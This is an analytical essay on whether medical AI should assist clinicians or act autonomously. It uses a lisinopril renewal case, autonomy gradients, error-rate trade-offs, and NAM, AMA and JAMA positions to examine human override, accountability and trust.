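# Augmented intelligence or autonomous AI in clinical practice, and how tolerance for machine error shapes trust

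## What it means for medical AI to assist or to act

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses a patient's records, images, test results or own words to do part of a clinician's job, such as reading a scan, suggesting a diagnosis or choosing a dose. Some programs do one narrow task, such as grading photographs of the retina. Others can address almost any clinical question because they run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can hold a conversation and reason through a case in words. Either kind can serve as augmented intelligence, which is designed to help a person judge a case and leaves the decision to them, or as autonomous AI, whose output takes effect in a patient's care without a clinician first approving that case.

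Whether medical AI assists or acts depends on how a clinic uses it more than on what kind of machine it is. An everyday request is enough to show this.

### One prescription at five levels

Suppose a 61-year-old woman has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for three years, and has a week of tablets left and no refills. She needs a renewal, which, unlike a refill, generally requires a licensed prescriber's authorisation (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Prescribers usually approve the renewal, but the advocacy group Public Citizen lists some of what they should consider first in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy May 13 2026* (2026): her condition may have changed, a laboratory test may be overdue, she may have side effects, or she may have started another medicine that interacts with this one. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium, occasionally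 enough to disturb the heart's rhythm, and some common painkillers make that more likely.

In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a "clinical autonomy gradient" of five levels, A0 to A4, and her request could fall at any of them.

At A0, informational support, the software shows the doctor relevant facts without proposing anything, such as the patient's last three blood-pressure readings, the date of her last potassium test, and the guideline on how often to repeat it. At A1, advisory decision support, the software proposes an action, perhaps a 90-day renewal plus a potassium test because the last one was 14 months ago. The doctor can ignore the proposal, and has to write the prescription either way.

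At A2, human-confirmed execution, a prescription complete with dose and pharmacy waits in a queue until the doctor releases it with a click. Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary, and they require the click to amount to "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization".

At A3, bounded delegated action, the software sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy without anyone approving it, provided her records and answers meet conditions the clinic set in advance. These might be that the drug is on a list, the dose is unchanged, she has had a normal potassium result in the past year, and she takes no new medicines. If the conditions aren't met, the request goes to a doctor. At A4, adaptive autonomous management, the software manages her blood-pressure treatment as a whole. It checks her home readings each week, raises the dose, orders the blood test, changes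 the drug if she develops a cough, and revises the plan as results come in.

The most important distinction for what follows is between A2 and A3, which Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary. The same software may write an identical prescription at both levels, but only A2 gives someone the chance to stop it before the patient takes the drug. Liu and Liu therefore assign a level by asking who has authority to execute and whether a human authorises the individual case. How strongly the software influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach and how freely it can change its own scope help to describe a system but do not determine its level.

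Other such scales, drawn up independently, put the break in much the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places the critical transition between advice and delegated execution. The Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766*, which would license clinical AI, defines "fully autonomous" as authorised to diagnose, treat, triage or prescribe without human supervision or intervention "for each distinct case".

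The word "autonomous" on a label is a poorer guide. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for their services. For billing purposes, its *CPT Appendix S* classifies AI software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, and divides autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a definitive diagnosis or a specific treatment, and a physician or other qualified professional must still implement or reject the recommendation. That is A1 or A2 on the JMIR gradient, and augmented intelligence by the definitions above. Case-by-case approval disappears only at Level II, where the action will go ahead unless someone uses a reasonable opportunity to negate it, and at Level III, where the software starts treatment and continues until someone intervenes. "Augmentative" can also mislead, because in the AMA's scheme it covers software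 that derives a new measure, such as a risk score, which is much narrower than "augmented intelligence".

### A level belongs to a task

Liu and Liu classify what they call a task-action pair within the workflow where a clinic deploys it, so one product can operate at several levels. It may summarise the woman's chart (A0), queue up a potassium test for a doctor's signature (A2) and send her renewal by itself (A3). Another clinic may use the same product but keep renewals at A2.

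The level of autonomy can also change while the software stays the same. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a prescription-renewal pilot in Utah that is designed so that physicians check early requests before the renewal is sent, later requests after it is sent, and eventually only the requests that the system refers to them. The level can also vary from patient to patient. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose software that acts alone on a defined subset of cases and supports the clinician on the rest.

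Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), engineers at ExxonMobil, draw the underlying distinction most plainly in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a paper about company software rather than medicine. They score an AI agent once for what it is technically able to do and again for what the organisation allows it to do. Ability sets only an upper limit on permission, which they compare to employees who could do a job unaided but must still ask before doing it. So a finding that a model diagnoses as well as a specialist bears on how high a hospital could place it on the gradient, but doesn't settle where the hospital should place it.

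Under the Iowa bill, high blood pressure in a stable patient would count as a chronic, noncritical condition. A company could offer advisory AI for it without a licence, but would need one if its software generated and executed the treatment plan with a clinician merely able to intervene.

### In the loop, on the loop, and the power to override

Engineers and regulators describe a person as being "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect, as at A2. A person on the loop watches the system and can step in, but does not approve each case. This is A3, or A4 if anyone is watching. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI include both arrangements and a third, "human-in-command". *Human oversight*, datacraft's guide for teams that build AI, explains this as people overseeing the system and deciding when and how to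 use it, if at all. In the lisinopril case, someone in command chose which drugs went on the list.

Writers use the terms for human oversight loosely. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) uses "human-on-the-loop" for an agent that prepares packages of low-risk work for a clinician to review, which many readers would call "human-in-the-loop". The right term depends on whether the package can take effect before the clinician has looked at it.

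And looking can be nominal. Officials in Utah tried to pin this down in draft legislation that they posted on November 24, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), they define meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. They then rule out five substitutes:

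- spot checks on a fraction of the outputs
- checking after the output has reached the patient
- a bare confirmation that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork
- a default under which the output takes effect if no clinician blocks it
- review by someone too overloaded, too rushed or too poorly informed to judge the case at hand

Under the fourth exclusion, the AMA's Level II would count as autonomous. The fifth is harder to apply because it is a matter of degree. If a doctor releases 200 renewals in an hour, spending 18 seconds on each, the clinic runs at A2 on paper but is hard to distinguish from A3 in practice.

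Override is a clinician's power to reject or change what the AI proposes. A doctor in the loop can override the AI simply by not approving its proposal. Override is much harder on the loop, because someone has to notice a bad renewal in time and have a way to undo it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates two things that people tend to confuse. Designers choose whether a human must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. A clinic can cancel a lisinopril prescription until the patient collects it. If she has already taken the tablets for two weeks and her potassium is rising, cancelling prevents further doses but doesn't undo the effects of those she has taken.

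In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, a companion paper on AI that moves instruments or patients' bodies, Liu and Liu (2026) conclude that humans must have control at a point where intervention can still affect the outcome. They would limit what the AI may do, however competent it is, according to how recoverable its failures are. That depends on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether the damage stays within bounds. The same questions apply reasonably well to prescriptions, and a hospital's promise of "human override" offers little assurance unless the hospital has answered them.

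### Missed cases and false alarms

How much this matters depends on how often the software is wrong, and it can be wrong in more than one way. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 patients ask to renew lisinopril, and 50 of them have dangerously high potassium. The software cannot measure potassium, so it calculates a risk score between 0 and 100 from each patient's chart and answers. It flags everyone above some threshold for a blood test before renewal.

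Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. With the threshold at 50, say the software flags 40 of the 50 ill patients, a sensitivity of 80%, and clears 855 of the 950 others, a specificity of 90%. It has missed ten people and sent 95 for a blood test they did not need. The clinic can move the threshold:

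| Flag scores above | Ill patients flagged | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 47 | 3 | 285 | 94% | 70% | 288 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 80% | 90% | 105 |
| 70 | 30 | 20 | 19 | 60% | 98% | 39 |

Every row describes the same software with a different cut-off. As Jia and colleagues note, raising sensitivity usually lowers specificity, though better information, such as a recent kidney test for every patient, could improve both. Lowering the cut-off from 50 to 30 finds seven more ill patients but adds 190 false alarms, or about 27 needless blood tests for each additional patient found. That may be worthwhile for a potentially fatal heart rhythm, but it would not be if each false alarm led to surgery. Mathematics alone can't determine which row to use, so somebody has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false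 alarm.

The last column is misleading. The threshold of 70 produces by far the fewest errors, 39 in 1,000, but misses 20 of the 50 ill patients. A program that cleared everyone would make 50 errors, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy even though it detected no ill patients. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a conference whether 95% accuracy is good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, or 80%, or 70%. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. Part of the trouble is that the question can't be answered as asked, because a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms.

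For the same reason, "the error rate of AI" is meaningful only for a specific task and group of patients. If only five in 1,000 patients had high potassium, the software in the middle row, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would find four of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

Error counts also need to be compared with the alternative. Ten missed patients and 95 false alarms compare well with a hurried doctor who misses 15 and orders 120 needless tests, but poorly with a clinic that tests everyone's potassium every year. For a patient who can't see a doctor, the fair comparison may be with running out of tablets.

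Finally, an evaluator needs a reference standard, which is the answer treated as correct. For potassium it is a laboratory measurement, and there is little to dispute. It is harder to establish whether the renewal was the right decision, and the evaluator may use the judgment of an expert panel or what the patient's own doctor did. If the doctor's decision is the standard, the doctor scores 100% by definition, and whenever the software is right and the doctor is wrong, the evaluator records an error by the software.

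The National Academy of Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2022) recommends that AI for now support people and let them override it, partly because the public has little tolerance for machine error. Others expect AI acting alone to provide better care than doctors who use it, and a third group would let AI take over one task at a time. They disagree about whether requiring a doctor's approval at A2 makes patients safer, and about how much error patients will tolerate once that approval is no longer required.

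## The case for AI that supports clinicians and patients

The standard argument for keeping medical AI in a supporting role dates from December 2019, when the National Academy of Medicine, a US health advisory body, first published the report it reissued in 2022. A Medical Xpress news item from that December, *AI's future potential hinges on consensus* (2019), described an "explosion of investment and development" without a consensus on responsible deployment.

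According to a notice in the 2019 edition of the National Academy of Medicine report, the views are those of individual contributors, and publication does not mean the Academy endorses them. Michael Matheny, a physician at Vanderbilt University, and three co-authors wrote the opening and closing chapters, which contain the main passages on augmented intelligence.

### The argument of 2019

Matheny and his co-authors begin with a shortage of human attention. Patients, carers and clinicians have to make sense of scans, genetic results, monitor readings, insurance claims and notes. The opening chapter of the National Academy of Medicine report describes the volume of this information as "far beyond human cognitive and decision-making capacities". Software can gather and sort much of it. Matheny and his co-authors prefer to call this augmented intelligence, because marketing and science fiction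 had led people to think of "artificial intelligence" as a replacement for human labour. The term descends from "amplifying intelligence", used by the cybernetician William Ross Ashby.

Three of the report's authors made the same case in a companion article in *JAMA*, the AMA's journal. "Realistically," they wrote, "the current opportunity is augmented intelligence" (quoted in Rowe, *Proceed with AI in healthcare, says national academy, but cautiously*). By this they meant AI that helps patients as well as clinicians to synthesise data, interpret it and make decisions. Doctors have since taken up AI in roughly this way. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites an AMA survey in which 39% of physicians who use AI had it summarise research or standards of care, while 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

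Full autonomy faced technical obstacles. *Potential Trade-Offs and Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Beam and colleagues, 2022), a chapter of the same report, recounts the case of a model that researchers built to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. The model learned that patients who also had asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data, but only because doctors had been sending those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that acted on the prediction might have withheld the treatment that was keeping those patients alive.

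In other models, the hour of a blood test could predict a patient's outcome better than its result, because a test at 2 a.m. usually means someone is worried about the patient. Such patterns may not hold in a hospital with different habits, or in the same hospital once doctors start relying on the model.

The regulatory obstacles were unclear liability and the lack of settled rules for software that keeps learning after approval. But Chen and colleagues mention that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had already approved some AI systems that could operate without a physician's oversight.

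The remaining premise is that the public has "an understandably low tolerance for machine error", as the National Academy of Medicine summary puts it. The summary infers that human override is important for developing users' trust. In the closing chapter of the academy's report, Matheny and his co-authors go further and consider it imprudent to deploy fully automated tools that could be inaccurate while the public tolerates so little error and regulation is lacking. They warn that the likely result is a third "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like those that followed earlier waves of enthusiasm. They therefore argue that near-term work should go into tools that support human thinking.

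This conclusion is provisional. The authors expect greater automation to become possible "as the field matures in accuracy and trust", and in 2019 they thought some business operations were nearly ready for full automation.

### The evidence about tolerance

Neither the summary nor the closing chapter cites a study for the claim that people have little tolerance for machine error. The closing chapter presents its findings "without providing the underlying evidence" and refers readers to earlier chapters for details.

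Chen and colleagues come closer to offering evidence, but they rely on an analogy with self-driving cars. They point out that accidents involving self-driving cars get outsized media attention even though they are far rarer than accidents involving human drivers. As stated, that comparison doesn't account for how few self-driving cars there were. Press coverage of car crashes is also a poor guide to how much error patients would accept from software that reads their mammograms.

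They do suggest that low tolerance for machine error might be understandable, because automation can have an outsized impact. A doctor who wrongly believes that patients on lisinopril never need a potassium test endangers only that doctor's patients. If 500 clinics use software with the same flaw, it endangers the patients of all 500, and there may be nobody on site to disagree. That alone makes it reasonable to hold the software to a higher standard than the doctor.

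Chen and colleagues admit that the standard AI must meet is unclear and that waiting for perfection may lead to deaths. They also warn against what the physician and informatician Isaac Kohane calls the "Superhuman Human Fallacy", which is to dismiss a system because it falls short of perfection or of the best human performer. These points are the start of an argument against deferring to the public's low tolerance for machine error, even though the report itself appeals to that tolerance.

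Opponents of the report's conclusion accept its premise. Emanuel, who co-wrote a 2026 *JAMA* article in favour of autonomous AI, told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that people tend to be "more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". But that is also an impression, and surveys and experiments are needed to measure the difference.

### Safer, or only more acceptable?

People who defend a clinician's power to override AI often combine two arguments. The safety argument is that a clinician who can reject the AI's output will catch some of its errors, so fewer patients will be harmed. The acceptance argument is that patients and clinicians will be more willing to use AI if a person can overrule it. In its sentence about override, the 2019 report makes only the acceptance argument, since it gives trust as the reason. The warning about an AI winter is also about acceptance, but of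 the whole field.

Two examples elsewhere in the report give the safety argument some support, but neither quite shows a person overriding an algorithm. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 study of metastatic breast cancer in which an algorithm and an expert pathologist together outperformed either alone, a result known as complementarity. That study combined two readings of a slide, which isn't the same as giving one reader a veto over the other. In the pneumonia example, people did catch the model's error, but they were researchers examining the model before any hospital used it, and they did not have to spot the error at the bedside, one patient at a time.

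The two arguments can lead to different conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 patients ask to renew their blood-pressure tablets. Software acting alone makes a harmful error for four of them. When a doctor approves each renewal, there are harmful errors for five, because doctors sometimes overrule the software when it is right. In this example, the safety argument for requiring a doctor's approval fails.

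But some patients may refuse to use a service that has no doctor in it. If 300 stay away and run out of tablets, and 2% of them come to serious harm, that adds six people to the roughly four whom the software harms among the rest. About ten people would then be seriously harmed without a doctor, compared with about five with one. The doctor's review would be worth having even though it made the answers slightly worse. If fewer than about 50 patients stayed away, fewer people would be harmed without the review.

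The acceptance argument depends on how patients respond when they learn that no doctor is involved, so a trial of diagnostic accuracy can't refute it. Their response could change within a few years as people get used to such services. Patients' acceptance may also be based on a mistake, if they trust a service because they believe a doctor checks every prescription when the doctor spends only a few seconds on each.

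The safety argument can also weaken over time through deskilling, in which clinicians lose an ability because they rely on a tool for it. Chen and colleagues raise this risk and ask whether future radiologists will still be able to read an X-ray without a computer. Radiologists who can't will be able to do little to check the computer's readings.

### Who looks at the normal cases?

The report's summary recommends augmented intelligence over full automation. One opportunity it lists under that recommendation is "filtering out normal or low acuity clinical cases" so that specialists can concentrate on work that needs their training. This may not be augmentation, depending on what happens to the cases the software filters out.

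The screening example in the previous section shows the trade-off between saving time and having a doctor review every case. At the lowest of the three thresholds, the software flags 332 of 1,000 patients for a blood test and clears the other 668, three of whom have dangerously high potassium. If a doctor still examines all 668, the software changes only the order of the queue and saves little time. If nobody examines them, the clinic saves a great deal of time, but the software decides those cases alone, which means the clinic is running at A3 for those patients. The three with dangerously high potassium are then given their tablets.

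A clinic could compromise by having a nurse review the cleared cases or a doctor check a sample. The report doesn't specify an arrangement, but most of the benefit it describes comes from specialists not reviewing these cases, so its recommendation seems to allow some autonomy for cases the software clears with high confidence. Missed cases are also the hardest errors to notice afterwards, because a patient whom the software has cleared has no reason to come back until she falls ill.

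### The lead author's priorities in 2025

Matheny returned to the subject in early 2025 as lead author, with Goldsack and colleagues, of *Artificial Intelligence In Health And Health Care*, a paper advising the incoming US administration as part of another National Academy of Medicine initiative. Its main text neither repeats nor withdraws the view that augmented intelligence should come first, and it does not discuss override or the public's tolerance for error. The paper describes AI as assisting with diagnosis, but it also calls for research into "semiautomated or automated analysis" of medical data to detect disease early.

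For safety, they rely mainly on checks on the whole system: testing at each hospital before use, continuous monitoring afterwards, and certification for software outside the FDA's remit. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that an electronic-records company had distributed nationally. One hospital's evaluation found that it had missed 1,709 (67%) of 2,552 patients with sepsis, whom clinical teams had identified. The clinicians were plainly a valuable backstop, but it took an evaluation across thousands of patients to show how poor the tool was. A doctor overriding it case by case might never have discovered this.

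Matheny and colleagues (2025) also doubt that doctors can carry all the responsibility. They see a problem with medicine's tradition of placing much of it on physicians when physicians cannot adequately evaluate the AI they use and might not know how its makers trained it. This is also a problem for the safety argument, since a doctor who can't evaluate an output has little basis for overriding it.

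### From a preferred term to a rule

The American Medical Association (AMA) reached a similar position slightly earlier. The AMA says its experts offered guidance and comments while the 2019 report was being prepared, and the report lists an AMA physician among its reviewers. The two organizations' agreement is therefore weaker evidence for that position than if they had reached it independently.

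AMA delegates endorsed their first policy on "augmented intelligence" at the 2018 annual meeting. Under the policy, AI should be transparent, clinically validated and designed with physicians' needs in mind. The policy has no rule about overriding the AI.

The American Medical Association followed with a second policy in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution by Tyroch (2026), reprints it in full in an appendix, along with the others. The press release announcing the policy quoted Gerald Harmon, a former chair of the AMA's board, who warned against letting the technology outrun doctors' "humanity and creativity". The policy itself is milder. It treats the level of automation as one factor in how strictly to regulate a system, and it assigns liability to the developers of "autonomous AI systems" for screening, diagnosis and treatment. The AMA uses "AI" to mean "augmented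 intelligence", so that phrase is a contradiction when spelled out. The delegates evidently expected autonomous systems to arrive whatever the policy called them.

Since November 2024, the AMA has held that, "with few exceptions", there should generally be a "qualified human" in the loop for medical decisions, able to intervene or override the AI's output. It defines a qualified human as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service independently, without AI. It also holds that the physician's judgment should come in earlier in the patient's care when the potential for harm is greater.

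The wording leaves a gap because a doctor who is only on the loop, watching automatic renewals on a screen, can also intervene. Another clause closes it for some uses by barring AI from producing records or communications on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and final review.

The definition of a qualified human is stricter, and it conflicts with the 2019 report by Matheny and colleagues. The first opportunity listed in that report is to help clinicians with less training perform tasks that only specialists now do. For example, a family doctor who never learned to grade photographs of the retina could use AI to do it. Under the AMA's definition, however, she isn't a qualified human for that service, so an eye specialist would have to be available. Where specialists are scarce, this requirement removes much of the benefit. Nurses and pharmacists do not qualify, however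 competent they are at the task.

There is a good reason for the strict version, though, because someone who can't do a task unaided will find it hard to tell when the software has done it badly. The family doctor could override the software but would often not know when to. The AMA's rule puts this safety concern first and reduces access to care as a result.

In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) extended its position to health insurers. Its 2024 policy had required a physician's review when software recommended limiting or denying care. The new policies, announced in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, oppose replacing physician review with autonomous or even semiautonomous AI in coverage decisions. They call for regular audits of insurers' tools, including whenever the model or its training data changes significantly. The AMA says AI should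 be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". For tools that advise clinicians, it wants standards that let a physician see the evidence behind a recommendation.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said in the same announcement that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". He treats this limit as permanent, since he does not restrict the claim to current AI. By contrast, Matheny and his co-authors had argued in 2019 from the state of the technology, the law and public opinion, all of which can change.

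In August 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) followed with a framework it developed with the Digital Medicine Society. Jennifer Goldsack of the society is second author on Matheny's 2025 paper. In November the AMA adopted a policy on licensing, which it presented under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

In March, Tyroch submitted a resolution to the AMA's section for private-practice physicians, asking the AMA to draft model laws that would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, the national body to which the state boards belong, from enabling independent licences for AI. The resolution cites Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, a bill in Congress that would explore letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs, and a think tank's model law for an autonomous AI provider. Without a licence of its own, AI needs either a licensed person behind each prescription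 or a special exemption such as Utah's. But refusing AI a licence doesn't settle how carefully the licensed person has to check each prescription.

The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, takes much the same view in a 2024 position statement. Medical Economics quotes its central sentence, that AI should "complement and not supplant" the reasoning and decisions of "physicians and other clinicians". The statement is broader than the AMA's rule because it includes clinicians who are not physicians. The College bases its position on its ethics manual and on concerns about safety and unequal care, and it calls for more research on how AI affects patients. Its critics read the statement as a firm limit. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the *JAMA* article that Emanuel co-wrote, quotes the College as holding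 that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making".

### If AI diagnoses better

Evidence that AI makes better decisions without a doctor would undermine the safety argument, and the acceptance argument would no longer hold if the public stopped objecting to AI deciding alone. In October 2026, Parsons and Rodman defended the clinician's role on other grounds. They argued that even if AI diagnoses better than doctors, weighing the patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome remain the clinician's work.

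The woman who takes lisinopril illustrates all three. Suppose the software correctly finds that her potassium is slightly high and that the likely cause is lisinopril together with the ibuprofen she takes for a bad knee. She works as a cleaner and can't do the job without a painkiller. She could stop the ibuprofen and perhaps lose shifts, change a blood-pressure drug that has worked well for three years, or keep taking both and repeat the test in a week.

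The diagnosis doesn't determine which of these options is right. Somebody has to find out how much the job matters to her and weigh that against the risk from her potassium level. If she carries on for the week, somebody has to decide that a small chance of a dangerous heart rhythm is acceptable. If it goes badly, somebody has to explain the decision to her or her family, answer for it and continue to look after her.

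In a related reply to the *JAMA* article, Whyte argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, EMARKETER reports. The opening chapter of the 2019 report makes a similar case for augmenting clinicians rather than replacing them, based on their capacity for empathy, courage and advocacy. It describes a doctor in California who used a video screen on a robot to tell a patient that he was dying. The hospital apologised. But a human delivered the news, so the case shows the value of having the doctor in the room more than the value of a human decision.

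Of the three arguments, the one about circumstances is probably the most likely to be weakened by progress in AI. A language model can ask the woman about her work and explain how each option would affect it, possibly at greater length than a doctor with ten minutes. Accepting risk is harder to hand over, but the risk is hers, and if she understands the choice, it isn't obvious that a clinician must accept it for her. The 2019 paper called for AI to support patients' decisions as well as clinicians'.

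The argument about owning the outcome looks more durable, since software can't lose a licence, appear before a court or sacrifice anything by apologising. But this doesn't mean a clinician must approve every case. A doctor who decides which patients can have automatic renewals, and who answers for the results, has accepted a risk and owns the outcome for everyone on the list. Parsons and Rodman make a strong case for having an accountable clinician somewhere in the arrangement. Their argument supports approval of each prescription only if individual circumstances vary in ways that no list of conditions can anticipate. That is plausible for the cleaner with the bad knee, but much less so for a patient whose dose, test results and other medicines haven't changed in years.

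### The professional interest

Critics can object that doctors' organisations have an obvious interest in concluding that doctors are indispensable. The AMA's own texts offer some support for this objection. Its 2018 and 2019 policies include physicians' professional satisfaction among the aims of medical AI. Under the 2019 policy, payment for clinical AI would depend partly on "alignment with clinical decision-making that is familiar to physicians", a test that a better but unfamiliar method could fail. Tyroch's resolution goes furthest, treating AI as a matter of scope of practice, the term for disputes over which professions may do what. Its preamble lists AI's benefits and recent moves to give it more independence, but mentions no harm to a patient. But the resolution was one member's proposal, and the AMA's adopted policies discuss bias, error and validation at length.

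The reply is that an interested party can still be right, and that doctors see what happens when software fails on a ward. Several of the AMA's demands protect patients more than they protect doctors' work, such as telling patients when AI affects their care and requiring a physician to review an insurer's refusal to pay. The AMA also created billing codes for autonomous AI, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to keep machines out. Supporters of autonomy have interests of their own. The *JAMA* article for autonomy appears on the website of the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, whose founder, Vinod Khosla, predicted in 2012 that machines would replace 80% of doctors.

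It is fair to ask what evidence would change each side's mind, since motives won't settle the matter. Matheny and his co-authors gave a partial answer in 2019, when they tied greater automation to improvements in accuracy and trust. The AMA's 2024 rule allows "few exceptions" to having a qualified human in the loop, but it does not list them or specify what evidence would qualify a system as one.

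## The case for AI that acts without a doctor

Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors expect a doctor's approval, which the AMA treats as a safeguard, to become a source of harm in much of medicine. Their August 2026 *JAMA* article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, makes the strongest case for this view. Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania who once advised the White House on health policy, and Abe Baker-Butler is a research fellow at the university. The other two are Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, and his son Neal, who runs Curai Health, an online primary care provider.

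Emanuel and his co-authors are also answering Robert Wachter, who predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors using AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". They rank AI alone above doctors using AI for "cognitive medical functions", the parts of a doctor's work that involve thinking rather than physically examining or treating patients.

### Five tasks

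They divide this thinking into five tasks: drawing out the relevant facts from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. At all five, they say, AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) give figures from the studies they cite, including these:

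| Task | Measure | AI | Physicians | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | History-taking rated favourably | 85% | 50% | 159 simulated consultations |
| Diagnosis | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% | 15.9% | 377 complex cases for the AI, 302 of them for the physicians |
| Choosing tests | Cost per case | $2,396 | $2,963 | 56 difficult cases |
| Treatment | Optimal recommendation | 77.1% | 67.1% | 461 real patients' cases |
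| Chronic disease | Median time to the best insulin dose | 15 days | more than 56 days | People with type 2 diabetes |

Most of these margins are large, but some of the studies tested the AI under conditions that favoured it. In the third row, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as the physicians and spent less on tests. However, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and few would choose to work that way on a difficult case. In the first row, Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, a model built for medical conversations, questioned simulated patients, who may be easier to interview than real patients who are frightened or have forgotten which tablets they take.

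Of the five studies, the insulin study is probably the best evidence for autonomy. It was a randomised trial in which patients used a voice-based AI to adjust their doses, so the software changed treatment rather than answering an exam question. But its task was also by far the narrowest.

Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated exams. A few recent studies still found physicians matching or beating AI, for instance at diagnosing intermittent atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Southwick (2026) reports the cardiologist Eric Topol's reply that the claim of AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine.

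The choice of studies is also open to dispute. Emanuel and his co-authors dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that newer models have also replaced the ones in the favourable studies. But there is a sound reason to treat the two groups differently. If models keep improving, the studies in which older models beat doctors still count, while those in which they lost may be out of date. Newer models don't resolve Topol's objection, though, because it concerns the use of simulated patients.

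Sumant Ranji, a physician writing for the University of California, San Francisco, has a more basic objection. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he notes that researchers traditionally assess healthcare by its structures (such as staffing), its processes (such as ordering the right test) and its outcomes (such as whether the patient recovers). The five tasks are all processes, and decades of work on improving quality have shown that doing better on measurable processes doesn't necessarily produce better care. Ranji cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

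That AI advised clinicians, so the trial can't show what it would have achieved alone. Ranji's general point still applies to the table, where even reaching the best insulin dose sooner is only a step towards fewer complications. Similarly, software might be better than a busy doctor at flagging that the woman taking lisinopril needs a potassium test, but she benefits only if she has the test and someone acts on the result.

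### How a check can add errors

Emanuel argued to Southwick against having doctors check the work of AI that beats them on average. If AI is right 99.9% of the time, he said, doctors who correct it "can also introduce errors", and the better the AI gets, the more likely a correction is to be a mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor reviews 10,000 AI decisions, fixes half of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overrules one in every 200 of the right ones.

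| AI's error rate | Errors by AI alone | Errors the doctor fixes | Errors the doctor adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 45 | 545 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | about 50 | about 100 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | about 50 | about 55 |

The doctor is equally skilled in every row. Review nearly halves the weakest AI's errors, makes no difference when the AI's error rate is about 1%, and increases the best AI's errors more than fivefold. In general, review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate times the share of errors the doctor fixes is greater than the AI's success rate times the share of correct decisions the doctor spoils.

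The argument is valid, but whether it applies in practice depends on facts about real doctors and real AI. None of the accuracy figures in the studies above is near 99.9%. If an AI's treatment recommendations are optimal 77.1% of the time, a reviewer can improve many of them, provided the reviewer can tell which are wrong. The count also treats all errors alike. Review could be worthwhile even in the bottom row if the five errors the doctor fixes would have been fatal and the 50 new ones are trivial.

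Emanuel and his co-authors also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. They attribute the worse results partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Lack of practice may also contribute. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a piece in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, reports that many participants in studies where AI alone beat people using the same AI had never used an advanced generative model.

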